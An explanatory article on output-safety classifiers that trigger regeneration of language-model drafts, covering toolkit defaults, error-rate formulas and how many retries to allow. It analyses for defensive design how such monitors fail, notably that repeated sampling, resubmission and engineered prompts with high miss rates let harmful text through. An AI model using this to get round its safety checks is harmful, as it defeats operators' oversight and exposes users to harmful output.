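# Classifiers that check generated text and trigger regeneration: how the loop works and where it fails

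## The loop and its parts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write text that their operators don't want anyone to read, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Many operators therefore put a classifier between the model and the user. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, and this one estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Some systems block any text the classifier flags. Others have the model write the text again and run the classifier on each new version until one passes or the attempts run out. If none passes, the user gets a refusal or some other safe reply.

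Filtering of this kind supplements training. Developers already train their models on human preferences and examples of harmless behaviour, but as BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out, training does not always prevent harmful output, and a classifier can still catch it while the model is in use. The classifier is also a trained model and makes mistakes. Each time the language model writes the text again, it may produce something harmless, or something harmful that the classifier misses.

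### From request to delivered text

A language model, the generator, writes a draft, and a separate model, the gatekeeper classifier, accepts or rejects it. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a bank robbery. The generator writes a draft, and the classifier scores it 0.7 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The operator has set a threshold of 0.5, so the system discards the draft and calls the generator again. The new draft scores 0.2, so the system delivers it without telling the user about the first one.

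The operator also sets an attempt limit, written K: the largest number of drafts the system may generate for one request. If the classifier rejects all K, the user receives the fallback. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
repeat up to K times:
    draft = generator(prompt)
    score = classifier(prompt, draft)
    if score <= threshold:
        deliver draft and stop
deliver fallback
```

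The classifier in this version reads the prompt along with the draft, because an answer like "two spoonfuls, then stir" is unclear without the question.

The loop relies on randomness. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt gives a different draft each time. Without this randomness, the classifier would score the same draft K times. A cache that returns the stored answer to a repeated call would have the same effect. The retry feature described in *Output Refinement*, part of the documentation for the Python library DSPy, gives each attempt its own ID so that the call bypasses the cache.

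### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The threshold is the score above which the system rejects a draft. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 as safer, because even a low score triggers the filter, but harmless text will sometimes trigger it too. At 0.8 or 0.9, more harmful text gets through, but the text that is flagged is more likely to be harmful. Some classifiers output a word instead of a score. For example, IBM's Granite Guardian returns "yes" in the company's sample code. Developers can still get a score from Granite Guardian by using Mellea, an open-source library from IBM's researchers. The sample code in Mellea's *Safety Guardrails* reads a score between 0 and 1 and blocks a user's message at 0.5 or above.

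A miss is a harmful draft that the classifier accepts. A false alarm is a harmless draft that it rejects. Here are 1,000 imaginary drafts for one prompt, a tenth of them harmful:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 10 (misses) | 90 | 100 |
| Harmless drafts | 828 | 72 (false alarms) | 900 |
| All drafts | 838 | 162 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful drafts that the classifier accepts: 10 out of 100, or 0.10. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless drafts that it rejects: 72 out of 900, or 0.08. The harmful share, p, is the probability that a single draft for a given prompt is harmful, which is 0.10 here. Together they give the acceptance rate, a, the probability that a single draft passes:

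a = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.838

p depends on the prompt as well as the generator. For a bread recipe request, p is close to zero. For a prompt engineered to extract weapon instructions, p might be 0.9, and the classifier, with the same error rates, would then accept only 182 drafts in 1,000. In practice, m and f also vary by prompt.

The error rates in the table are invented but close to those of real classifiers. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless user prompts. WildGuard and an earlier version of Granite Guardian each labelled about 89% of the harmful prompts and about 92% of the harmless ones correctly. Meta's Llama Guard 4 correctly labelled 94% of the harmful prompts but only 64% of the harmless ones, so it would have blocked more than a third of the harmless requests.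 A gatekeeper classifier checks drafts rather than prompts, which is a different task, so these percentages don't transfer directly. Other current classifiers include Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy that the operator writes.

The term "false positive" refers to opposite errors in work on safety filters and in work on checking computer-written code. In work on safety filters, a "positive" is usually a text that the filter flags, so a false positive is a false alarm. Google uses the term this way in its guidance for developers. Papers on checking code usually call a program that passes the check a positive, so their false positive is a faulty program that the check missed.

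### Choices in building the loop

When the classifier rejects a draft, the system can redraw, which means generating a new draft from the same prompt with no information about what went wrong. It can also ask for a rewrite with feedback, giving the generator the rejected draft and the classifier's reasons. The Python toolkit Guardrails AI uses feedback in an example from its *Use on_fail actions*. The prompt asks for a made-up person with an email address, and a detector for personal data checks the reply. After one round of feedback, the generator returns a "fictional person" whose name and email address are placeholder tags, so the text passes the check but doesn't give the user the details the prompt asked for.

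A second decision is which model does the checking. A gatekeeper classifier is by definition a separate model, but many developers have the generator's own model check the drafts instead. In CrewAI's *Tasks*, the documentation for a toolkit that builds teams of AI agents, a developer can write the criterion as an ordinary sentence, and the agent's own language model judges the output against it. This is convenient, but a model that doesn't recognise text as harmful when writing it may not recognise it when checking either. A language model can also fail to return a verdict, for example if it reasons at length and reaches its output limit first. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit treats an empty answer from the safety check as "unsafe" and blocks the text.

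A system can check a whole answer at once or in parts. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it, which they can't do if the classifier needs the whole answer first. The Java library described in LangChain4j's *Guardrails* holds the words back and replays them once the checks succeed, so the user sees nothing in the meantime. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, asking the model again is incompatible with word-by-word display in its library. Checking in parts lets a system stop a bad draft early. When the output is a form with several fields, Guardrails AI can also have the model regenerate only the incorrect values.

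Finally, the operator must decide what the user gets when all K drafts have failed. There are four common fallbacks:

- A refusal, in which the system tells the user that it will not answer the request.
- A canned reply, meaning any stored text that stands in for the answer. It might change the subject or give a helpline number. In practice it is often a stored refusal; Google's example is an apology from a language model that "can't help you with this request".
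- The last draft, even though the classifier rejected it. Mellea works like this by default: unless the developer asks for the full record of attempts, Mellea's *Inference-Time Scaling* has the library return the final generation whether or not it passed.
- The lowest-scoring draft, the one that the classifier rated least harmful of those it rejected. DSPy has an equivalent, except that its scores are rewards, where high is good, so it returns the draft with the highest.

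A refusal or a canned reply contains nothing that the generator wrote for this request. Delivering the last draft or the lowest-scoring one gives the user text that has already failed the check. That may be tolerable for a summary that runs ten words over, but it makes little sense for a suspected bomb recipe.

### Blocking once, and picking the best of N

Two similar designs are easy to confuse with the loop. The simpler one is a filter that blocks flagged text without regenerating it. Clark builds one from two IBM models in *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian*. An assistant model answers the user's question, Granite Guardian checks the answer, and the web page either shows the answer or withholds it and displays the classifier's findings. The filter in IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* likewise replaces flagged output with the notice "Potentially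 harmful text removed".

A block-once filter is the loop with K set to 1. A larger K matters most to users with harmless requests, because after a false alarm the next draft may well pass, whereas a block-once filter would leave them without an answer. But the system cannot tell a false alarm from a correct rejection, so it also redrafts answers to harmful requests, and each new draft is another chance for the classifier to miss harmful text. Huang and colleagues object to what they call "hard gating", in which a flag forces a fixed refusal, because it throws out useful answers. They have a guard model read the user's request and attach a short warning to it before the generator writes anything, rather than using a loop.

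Best-of-N selection is the other related method. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) describes it as one of the standard strategies for choosing a single answer from a batch of candidates. The system generates N drafts, scores them all and delivers the one with the best score. It has no threshold, so it delivers a draft even when all N are bad. If three drafts have harm scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 and the loop's threshold is 0.5, the loop delivers the 0.4 draft and never generates the others, while best-of-three delivers the 0.1 draft. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, best-of-three delivers the 0.8 draft, while a loop with a refusal as its fallback refuses. Best-of-N always generates N drafts but can do so in parallel, whereas the loop often stops after one and makes the user wait when it doesn't.

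The names of these methods are a poor guide to how they work. DSPy's BestOfN module, for example, is a loop with a best-draft fallback. It stops at the first draft to reach the threshold and picks the best of the batch only if none does.

### Which toolkits retry, and how often

Several toolkits that wrap checks around a language model can run the loop automatically. Their default limits are low.

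| Toolkit | Setting and default | Drafts allowed by default | What the generator receives after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain4j | maxRetries = 2 | 2 | The same prompt, or the prompt plus a message |
| Guardrails AI | num_reasks = 1 | 2, if the developer turns re-asking on | The criteria that the draft failed |
| CrewAI | guardrail_max_retries = 3 | 4 | The error message |
| Mellea | loop_budget = 2 | 2 or 3 | The same prompt or the reasons, depending on the strategy |
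| DSPy | N, chosen by the developer | N | Nothing new (BestOfN) or generated hints (Refine) |

The settings differ in whether they count the first draft. LangChain4j's maxRetries includes it, so a value of 2 permits a single retry, while CrewAI's limit counts only the retries. Mellea's documentation is inconsistent. *Inference-Time Scaling* counts retries after the first draft, but in Mellea's introductory example the same setting is the total number of requests. Anyone who wants a particular K has to test how the setting behaves.

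LangChain4j's plain retry repeats the original prompt but keeps the rejected response in the conversation sent to the generator. The new draft is therefore not independent of the old one, whereas a redraw would be.

These loops exist mainly to fix unreliable output, such as a malformed data file or a summary that is too long, and a failed check for harmful text may not trigger a retry by default. LangChain4j's ready-made check for data format sends the model back to try again. Its ready-made check for content, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether the response reveals personal data, stops with an error unless the developer configures a retry. In Guardrails AI, the default response to a failed check is to log the failure and pass the text on unchanged. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* gives the example of a toy check for bad language that the output "damn you!" fails, yet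 under the default the user still sees it. Even with re-asking on, the toolkit can return invalid text when the attempts run out. It marks the text as having failed validation, but according to Guardrails AI's *Guards*, the developer's code has to check for that marker. When LangChain4j runs out of attempts, it raises an error instead, which at least forces someone to choose a fallback.

According to Mellea's *Generative Programming*, the probability that the output meets the developer's requirements "approaches 1" as the budget of attempts grows. This is true if code can check the requirement exactly, as with a thirty-word limit, and each new draft has a reasonable chance of complying. When a classifier does the checking, more attempts make it nearly certain that some draft will pass, but not that the draft meets the requirement. If nearly every draft for a prompt is harmful, the one that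 passes may well be a harmful draft that the classifier failed to catch.

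## How classifier errors reach the final text

For a single prompt, the probability that an accepted draft is harmful can be calculated from the harmful share p, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. The calculation assumes that the system redraws after every rejection, that drafts are independent, and that p, m and f stay the same from one draft to the next. At first, it also assumes that the fallback is a refusal.

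### Four formulas for a single prompt

On each attempt, the classifier accepts a harmful draft with probability pm and a harmless one with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Together these make up the acceptance rate a, so the harmful share among accepted texts is

pm / a

The user gets a refusal only if the classifier rejects all K drafts. The chance of that is

(1 − a)^K

The system always generates a first draft. It generates a second with probability 1 − a, a third with probability (1 − a)², and so on up to the K-th. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of drafts:

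1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(K − 1) = (1 − (1 − a)^K) / a

Every draft that the system generates has probability pm of being a miss, and a miss ends the loop, so one request can produce at most one. The chance that the user receives harmful text is therefore pm multiplied by the expected number of drafts:

(pm / a)(1 − (1 − a)^K)

The chance that the user receives something harmful thus grows in proportion to the amount of computation. If retries make the system generate four times as many drafts for a prompt, both are four times as high.

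Researchers studying maths and code have derived the same formulas for correct and incorrect answers. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) analyses a loop that returns the first accepted answer and abstains after a fixed number of rejections, and gives the probability that it returns an answer and the expected number of rounds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an equivalent of the fourth formula for a system that generates a batch of answers and picks at random among the accepted ones. The two designs give the same result because the drafts are independent, so taking the first accepted draft is equivalent to picking an accepted draft at random.

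### Retries don't make accepted text safer

The expression pm/a does not depend on K because the generator and the classifier are the same on every attempt. A draft that passes on the tenth attempt is therefore just as likely to be harmful as one that passes on the first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that resampling likewise cannot lower the probability that a program that passes a set of tests is faulty, so this probability limits accuracy however much computing the developer uses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that the flawed share of accepted solutions to maths problems depends on the generator's ability and the checker's defect rate, not on the number of samples. To lower that share, a developer has to improve the generator or the classifier.

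When the fallback is a refusal, each retry raises the total chance that a request results in a delivered harmful text. This chance is pm at K = 1 and reaches pm/a with no attempt limit. The additional harmful texts all come from requests that would otherwise have ended in a refusal. The harmful share of these newly delivered texts is again pm/a, so the number of harmful texts per delivered answer stays the same as K grows. An operator will see the increase only by counting harmful texts per request.

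Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC-n-reroll* that a classifier whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a classifier accepts or rejects each draft by flipping a coin, and 95% of the drafts for a prompt are harmful. With one attempt, the user receives harmful text 47.5% of the time instead of 95%, but only because the classifier refuses half of all requests. With unlimited retries, no request is refused and the user receives harmful text 95% of the time.

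The same paper also shows accuracy rising as a system generates more drafts, but those extra drafts come from a stricter threshold, which changes m and f. Extra attempts at the same threshold only change how often the user gets an answer.

According to Aksu, passing the classifier multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by m/(1 − f). With m = 5% and f = 2%, that is 0.05/0.98, or about one twentieth. A redraw doesn't apply the factor again, because the new draft starts from the generator's original odds. A second classifier that checks the same draft applies the factor again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. That condition is hard to meet. Iyengar reports that a third of a model's wrong answers to a set of maths problems were each marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

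### An ordinary prompt and a hard prompt

This example keeps the error rates at m = 5% and f = 2% and compares two prompts. The ordinary prompt, such as a request for a short story, produces harmful drafts 1% of the time. The hard prompt, engineered to extract dangerous instructions, produces them 95% of the time. The classifier accepts 97.07% of drafts for the ordinary prompt and 9.65% for the hard one.

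| Prompt | Attempt limit | Harmful text | Harmless text | Refusal | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | K = 1 | 0.05% | 97.02% | 2.93% | 1 |
| Ordinary | K = 2 | 0.0515% | 99.86% | 0.09% | 1.03 |
| Ordinary | No limit | 0.0515% | 99.95% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Hard | K = 1 | 4.75% | 4.9% | 90.35% | 1 |
| Hard | K = 5 | 19.6% | 20.2% | 60.2% | 4.1 |
| Hard | K = 20 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 13.1% | 9.0 |
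| Hard | No limit | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0% | 10.4 |

For ordinary prompts, retrying prevents most refusals and adds very few harmful texts. Out of a million such requests, a system with one attempt refuses 29,300 and delivers 500 harmful texts. A second attempt cuts the refusals to about 860 and adds about 15 harmful texts. Roughly two thirds of the original refusals were false alarms. In the other third, the classifier correctly rejected a harmful draft, but the user's request was harmless and a new draft was very likely to be fine.

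A checker can leave users worse off than no checker if the system gets only one attempt. In an example from Iyengar, a language model scored an AI agent's proposed bug fixes. When the agent proposed one fix per bug, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and the agent had no others to offer.

Retrying is a much worse trade on the hard prompt. Going from one attempt to five raises the chance that the user receives harmful text from 4.75% to 19.6%. With no limit, the user receives harmful text about half the time, even though the classifier catches 95% of harmful drafts. The odds that a draft is harmful start at 19 to 1, and the classifier divides them by about twenty, making them roughly even for texts that pass. A second classifier with the same error rates and fully independent mistakes would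 divide the odds by about twenty again, so about 4.7% of the texts that pass both would be harmful.

Retries also raise the harmless column, but for a prompt like this one, many of the harmless drafts are probably refusals that the generator wrote itself. If so, the retries greatly increase harmful deliveries while replacing a stored refusal with a newly written one, which benefits almost nobody. Retries help only if the harmless drafts contain an answer that a legitimate user could use.

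There is some evidence that prompts with p well away from 0 and 1 are common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). The model's safety decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, so a redraw can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. With a different model as judge, the figure was 27.3%.

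At p = 100%, the generator never writes a harmless draft, so every text that passes is a harmful one the classifier missed. With m = 5%, the chance that a harmful text gets through is 22.6% at K = 5 and 64.2% at K = 20, and it approaches 100% as K grows. The operator doesn't fully control the number of tries, because a user who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again. Four submissions with K = 5 give the generator as many tries as one submission with K = 20.

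### How the fallback changes the result

All of these figures are for a system that sends the user a refusal after K rejections. Sending a canned reply instead would not change them, but delivering the last rejected draft would change them greatly.

On the hard prompt, the classifier rejects 90.35% of drafts, and 99.9% of those are harmful, calculated as p(1 − m)/(1 − a). With K = 5, the loop delivers a harmful draft that the classifier missed 19.6% of the time, as before. In the 60.2% of cases where all five drafts fail, it now delivers a rejected draft, which is almost certainly harmful. The total chance of delivering a harmful draft is 79.7%.

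| Fallback on the hard prompt | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4.75% | 19.6% | 42.8% | 49.2% |
| Last rejected draft | 95% | 79.7% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

If the loop allows only one attempt and falls back to the last draft, the classifier has no effect, because the user receives the same draft whatever the verdict. More attempts reduce harm from p towards pm/a. If the fallback is a refusal, more attempts instead increase harm towards the same value. Retrying may therefore seem like a safety measure to a developer who tests a loop that returns its final draft, as Mellea does by default, because harm falls as the attempt limit rises. But replacing that final draft with a refusal would reduce harm far more than any number of attempts.

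Delivering the lowest-scoring draft is hardly better. When the classifier rejects all five drafts for the hard prompt, the chance that at least one of them is harmless is only about 0.6%. A score that always picked a harmless draft when there was one would lower the total chance of harm to 79.5%. The lowest-scoring draft might still be milder than the others, but these figures don't capture that benefit because they count each draft only as harmful or harmless.

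Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used this fallback in an early version of the loop at DeepMind. Their system generated up to four drafts, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring one. They used a separate automatic scorer to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The loop cut this rate from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. The higher rate that remained for toxic prompts fits the arithmetic for prompts with a high p, although the figures don't separate toxic drafts that the classifier missed from those that the fallback returned.

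### The generator's distribution survives the filter

The formulas so far treat all harmful texts alike. The same reasoning applies to individual texts and shows how the loop changes the generator's overall output.

Let g(y) be the probability that the generator writes a particular text y in response to the prompt. If the classifier accepts y, the system delivers it on the k-th attempt with probability (1 − a)^(k − 1) × g(y), since the classifier must first have rejected k − 1 other drafts. Adding up the K attempts gives g(y)(1 − (1 − a)^K)/a. The chance that the system delivers anything at all is 1 − (1 − a)^K. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of y among delivered texts:

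g(y) / a if the classifier accepts y, and 0 if it rejects y

So the filter deletes the rejected texts and scales up all the others by the same factor, 1/a. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* for a loop with no attempt limit. It also holds with a limit, because the limit cancels out of the calculation above. In the paper's example, a model is 100 times more likely to write that people first grew potatoes in South America than that they first grew them in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio is still exactly 100 afterwards.

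Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for their purpose, which is to make text meet a strict requirement, such as containing a given word, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. They prove that no other way of excluding the rejected texts stays closer to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The divergence is −log a. With natural logarithms, it is 0.03 for the ordinary prompt above, where the filter barely changes anything, and 2.3 for the hard one.

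A harm classifier, unlike a search for a word, makes mistakes. The filter passes the harmful drafts that the classifier misses, and rejecting the other harmful drafts makes the missed ones a larger share of the output. Suppose that the classifier catches every harmful draft for the hard prompt except those written in a slang missing from its training data, and that these make up 4.75% of all drafts. The filter then passes 9.65% of drafts, so the scaling factor is 1/0.0965, or about 10.4, and the slang drafts make up 49.2% of what the system delivers.

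Faster sampling doesn't lower the harmful share of delivered texts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records openings that can only lead to invalid text and excludes them from later draws. It needs fewer model runs per valid sample than plain redrawing and samples from exactly the same restricted distribution. If a developer applied the idea to a loop with a fixed K and a refusal as the fallback, more requests would end in a delivered text, but the harmful share of those texts would stay at pm/a.

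*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It forbids any next token that makes the predicted chance of a safe ending too low, then scales up the probabilities of the rest. This gives the closest permitted distribution to the original model's at each step, but the distribution over whole texts can still differ from what redrawing produces. Kim and colleagues explain why with the example of a ban on a single word. Redrawing makes every opening that tends to lead to the word less likely, whereas removing the word only when it would appear leaves those openings as common as before.

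### When the assumptions fail

Real drafts for the same prompt are not always independent, and how retries affect harm depends on what the drafts have in common. If each redraw is nearly a copy of the last, the classifier will give it nearly the same score. If the first draft fails, all K drafts will then fail, and with a refusal as the fallback, the chance of harm stays at pm. The retries don't increase harm, but false alarms still end in refusals.

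The chance of harm is higher if the drafts are worded differently but are either all harmful or all harmless. This could happen when a toolkit leaves the rejected response in the conversation, as LangChain4j does, and the generator keeps producing similar content. Suppose the first draft for the hard prompt determines whether all the later ones are harmful, but the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful draft. The chance of harm at K = 20 is then 60.9%, compared with 42.8% for independent drafts, and with no limit it is 95%. The formulas overestimate the chance of harm if a rejection makes the next draft less likely to be harmful, which is the aim of rewriting with feedback.

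The error rates in the formulas must also be those for the prompt in question. The formulas hold even if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, because the generator supplies the randomness, and m is the share of the generator's harmful drafts for this prompt that the classifier accepts. So m depends on both the classifier and the generator. Iyengar found that the standard tests in a programming benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. An operator who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure the classifier's error rates again.

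Benchmarks usually report a classifier's average error rate over many prompts, which can be far from its error rate on the prompts that matter most. If the classifier misses 20% of harmful drafts on the hard prompt instead of 5%, the chance of harm at K = 5 is 59.2%, three times the earlier figure. Someone trying to defeat the classifier will search for prompts like this.

A higher false alarm rate also increases harm, because each false alarm sends the loop back for another draft, which may contain harmful text that the classifier misses. Stroebl and colleagues regard the rejection of correct programs as the lesser problem, since the system can generate more. That is true of the rejected program or story itself, but it doesn't account for the risk from the extra draft. On the ordinary prompt with no attempt limit, raising f from 2% to 36% raises the chance of harm from 0.0515% to 0.079%.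 With one attempt, the chance of harm is pm, which doesn't depend on f.

Iyengar measured how misleading average error rates can be, using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 64 candidate answers to each. Having nine calls to language-model judges vote on each candidate, instead of relying on a single call, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast from the judges' average error rates had predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that used separate error rates for each question predicted 4.6. The first forecast was too high because it ignored how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. If a safety classifier's accuracy varies with the prompt, an operator who puts its average m and f into the formulas above would get similarly misleading forecasts.

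## How many attempts to allow

Across the many prompts an operator serves, texts accepted late are riskier on average than texts accepted early. For most ordinary prompts, the first draft passes, so the prompts left after several rejections are mostly ones for which the generator keeps writing harmful text. For any one prompt, texts accepted late are no riskier than texts accepted early.

### What repeated rejection reveals

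Suppose that 99% of requests are like the ordinary prompt above and 1% are like the hard one. The error rates stay the same (m = 5%, f = 2%), so the classifier rejects 2.93% of drafts for ordinary prompts and 90.35% of drafts for hard ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt is hard after j rejections is

0.01 × 0.9035^j / (0.01 × 0.9035^j + 0.99 × 0.0293^j)

Each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by 0.9035/0.0293, or about 31. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one rejection brings them to about 1 to 3 and a second to nearly 10 to 1. Here is what happens to a million requests:

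| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Share with hard prompts | Harmless texts delivered | Harmful texts delivered | Harmful share of delivered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 960,988 | 970 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 38,042 | 24% | 28,585 | 444 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 9,013 | 91% | 1,225 | 388 | 24% |
| 4 | 7,400 | 99.7% | 386 | 350 | 48% |

The number of harmless texts accepted drops sharply after the second attempt because hardly any ordinary prompts remain. The number of harmful texts accepted falls slowly because the classifier rejects most drafts for hard prompts, so those prompts go through further attempts. With no limit, about 5,400 harmful texts would be accepted per million requests, compared with 1,414 with two attempts. The harmful share of texts accepted in late attempts levels off at 49.2%, the same share as for hard prompts alone.

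### When another attempt is worth making

Let B be the benefit of delivering a harmless text instead of the fallback, and C the cost of delivering a harmful one. If computing is free, another attempt is worth making as long as

B × (chance that the next draft is harmless and accepted) > C × (chance that it is harmful and accepted)

Both chances are averages over the two kinds of prompt, weighted by how likely each kind is after the rejections so far. The rule simplifies to trying again while the expected number of harmless deliveries per harmful one exceeds C/B. In the example, that number is 991 at the first attempt, 64 at the second, 3.2 at the third and 1.1 at the fourth, and then falls towards 1.03.

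| A harmful text costs, in units of B | Best attempt limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 |
| More than 991 | 0 |

A limit of zero means the operator would do better not to answer this mix of requests until it has a better generator or classifier.

The rule uses only the expected value of the next attempt. This is enough because each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard, which lowers the expected value of the next attempt. Once an attempt has a negative expected value, all later ones do too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a rule of the same form to a model that is still working through an answer. The model abstains when the expected value of continuing drops below the value of abstaining.

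These limits are probably too generous because they are based on counting every harmless draft from a hard prompt as fully useful. If those drafts are all refusals, no more useful than the stored one, the third attempt yields only 2.1 useful texts per harmful one, and the fourth yields 0.07. A fourth attempt would then make sense only if the harm from a harmful text were less than a fourteenth of the benefit from a useful one.

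The best limit also depends on the classifier. If it rejects 36% of the drafts for ordinary prompts (f = 36%), a rejection is weak evidence that the prompt is hard. After one rejection, the probability that it is hard is only 2.5%. When a harmful text costs 100 times B, the best limit is then three attempts instead of one. Replacing a poor classifier with a good one therefore lowers the best limit.

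Rejections also remain evidence about a prompt when a user sends it again. A system that resets its count each time discards that evidence and treats a prompt that has just failed three times as 99% likely to be ordinary.

### The experiment on computer code

The main experimental result on attempt limits comes from Stroebl and colleagues, who used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output), which served as the imperfect classifier. They ran the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which accepted programs were correct. For example, one task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also chopped the decimals off every number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

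One study generated 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model, then simulated a loop that took programs in random order until one passed the unit tests or K attempts had been made. A correct program scored 1 point and returning no program scored 0. The penalty for a faulty program that passed the tests was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The study reshuffled the programs 1,000 times and averaged the scores for each K.

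With a penalty of 4 for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts, K, was at most 5 for all four models in the comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero, because the expected loss from faulty programs exceeded the gain from correct ones even on the first attempt. These limits don't reflect the price of computing, which the experiment set to zero. The share of faulty programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, and the researchers traced the rise to the mix of tasks. Each model solved many tasks almost every time and others almost never, with few in between. The easy tasks were finished early, which left the hard ones, for which an accepted program was more likely to be faulty.

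The Code Llama and Command families were an important exception to the pattern of low limits. The faulty share rose steeply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for these families, and their best K was much higher, especially when faulty programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation. One possibility is that a weaker model often fails even on tasks it can solve, so a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the task is hard.

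Their theoretical model has the same structure as the example with two kinds of prompt. Here are its values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 42% |
| Chance that a program is correct | 87% | 13% |
| Chance that the tests accept a correct program | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that the tests accept a faulty program | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that the tests reject a program | 9.75% | 65.25% |

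One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. The number of correct programs accepted per faulty one is 5.1 on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second, 0.72 on the third and 0.62 on the fourth. The best K is therefore 3 if a faulty program costs 0.7 points, 2 if it costs 1 point and 1 if it costs 2. Above 5.1 points it is zero. When the researchers fitted the model to each generator and set the cost at 10, the best K was zero for almost all of them. (The printed formula for the value of the k-th attempt uses the updated probabilities of easy and hard tasks where the original shares belong. This changes the size of the values but not their signs, so the best K is the same.)

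### From faulty programs to harmful text

The numbers from this experiment don't transfer to harmful text, although the mechanism should. In the HumanEval model, 42% of tasks are hard, so a single rejection is strong evidence that a task is hard. If only 1% of a chatbot's prompts are hard, it takes two rejections to reach the same conclusion. The unit tests also never rejected a correct program, whereas safety classifiers do reject harmless text. Both differences favour allowing somewhat more attempts for harmful text.

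Other differences favour a lower limit. A hard programming task still has a correct solution, which is useful even if it takes thirty attempts to find, while with a request for weapon instructions there may be nothing useful to find. People who send such requests, unlike people who write programming exercises, may also choose their wording to get past the classifier. That would raise the miss rate on the prompts that use up the most attempts.

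The harm from a mistake is also harder to quantify. Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence about how that harm compares with the loss of a good output in any real use of code, and they expect the ratio to vary widely. For text it must vary even more. A swear word in a short story might be a few times as bad as losing the story, while usable instructions for a weapon could be worse than losing any number of stories.

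*The Instability of Safety*, which covers four small models, gives direct evidence that the share of harmful replies differs sharply between prompts. For 72% to 82% of its harmful prompts, depending on the model, all 20 replies received the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), usually refusal. Requests for copyrighted text made up much of the remainder. The label varied for 89% of these requests, and models complied fully in 45.9% of runs on them. Labels for requests about self-harm hardly varied.

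So there is a large group of prompts with p near zero and a smaller group for which retries can change the outcome. The study used plain requests with no special wording to defeat the model's training, so its results can't show how common prompts with p = 95% are. The results also suggest that many of the prompts in the middle involve copyright, where a miss does far less harm than it would for weapons. An operator could set a separate attempt limit for each type of harm if the classifier reports the type.

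### What later work has confirmed and qualified

Newer studies support the ceiling on accuracy, but several of them show success rising or holding steady as attempts increase. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) paired 12 language models as generators with the same 12 as checkers. The generator tried up to ten times, stopping when the checker marked an answer correct. If the checker accepted none, the system kept the last answer. With more attempts, the gain in accuracy should approach a limit equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without a checker. This limit predicted the actual gains considerably better at ten attempts than at three, as expected if three attempts are often too few to reach it.

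Iyengar likewise proves that the chance of delivering a correct answer never falls as the number of attempts grows. This is consistent with the low limits that Stroebl and colleagues found, because Iyengar counts a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures, so an extra attempt can't make the result worse. Extra attempts can do harm only when a wrong answer is worse than none, as is normally the case with harmful text.

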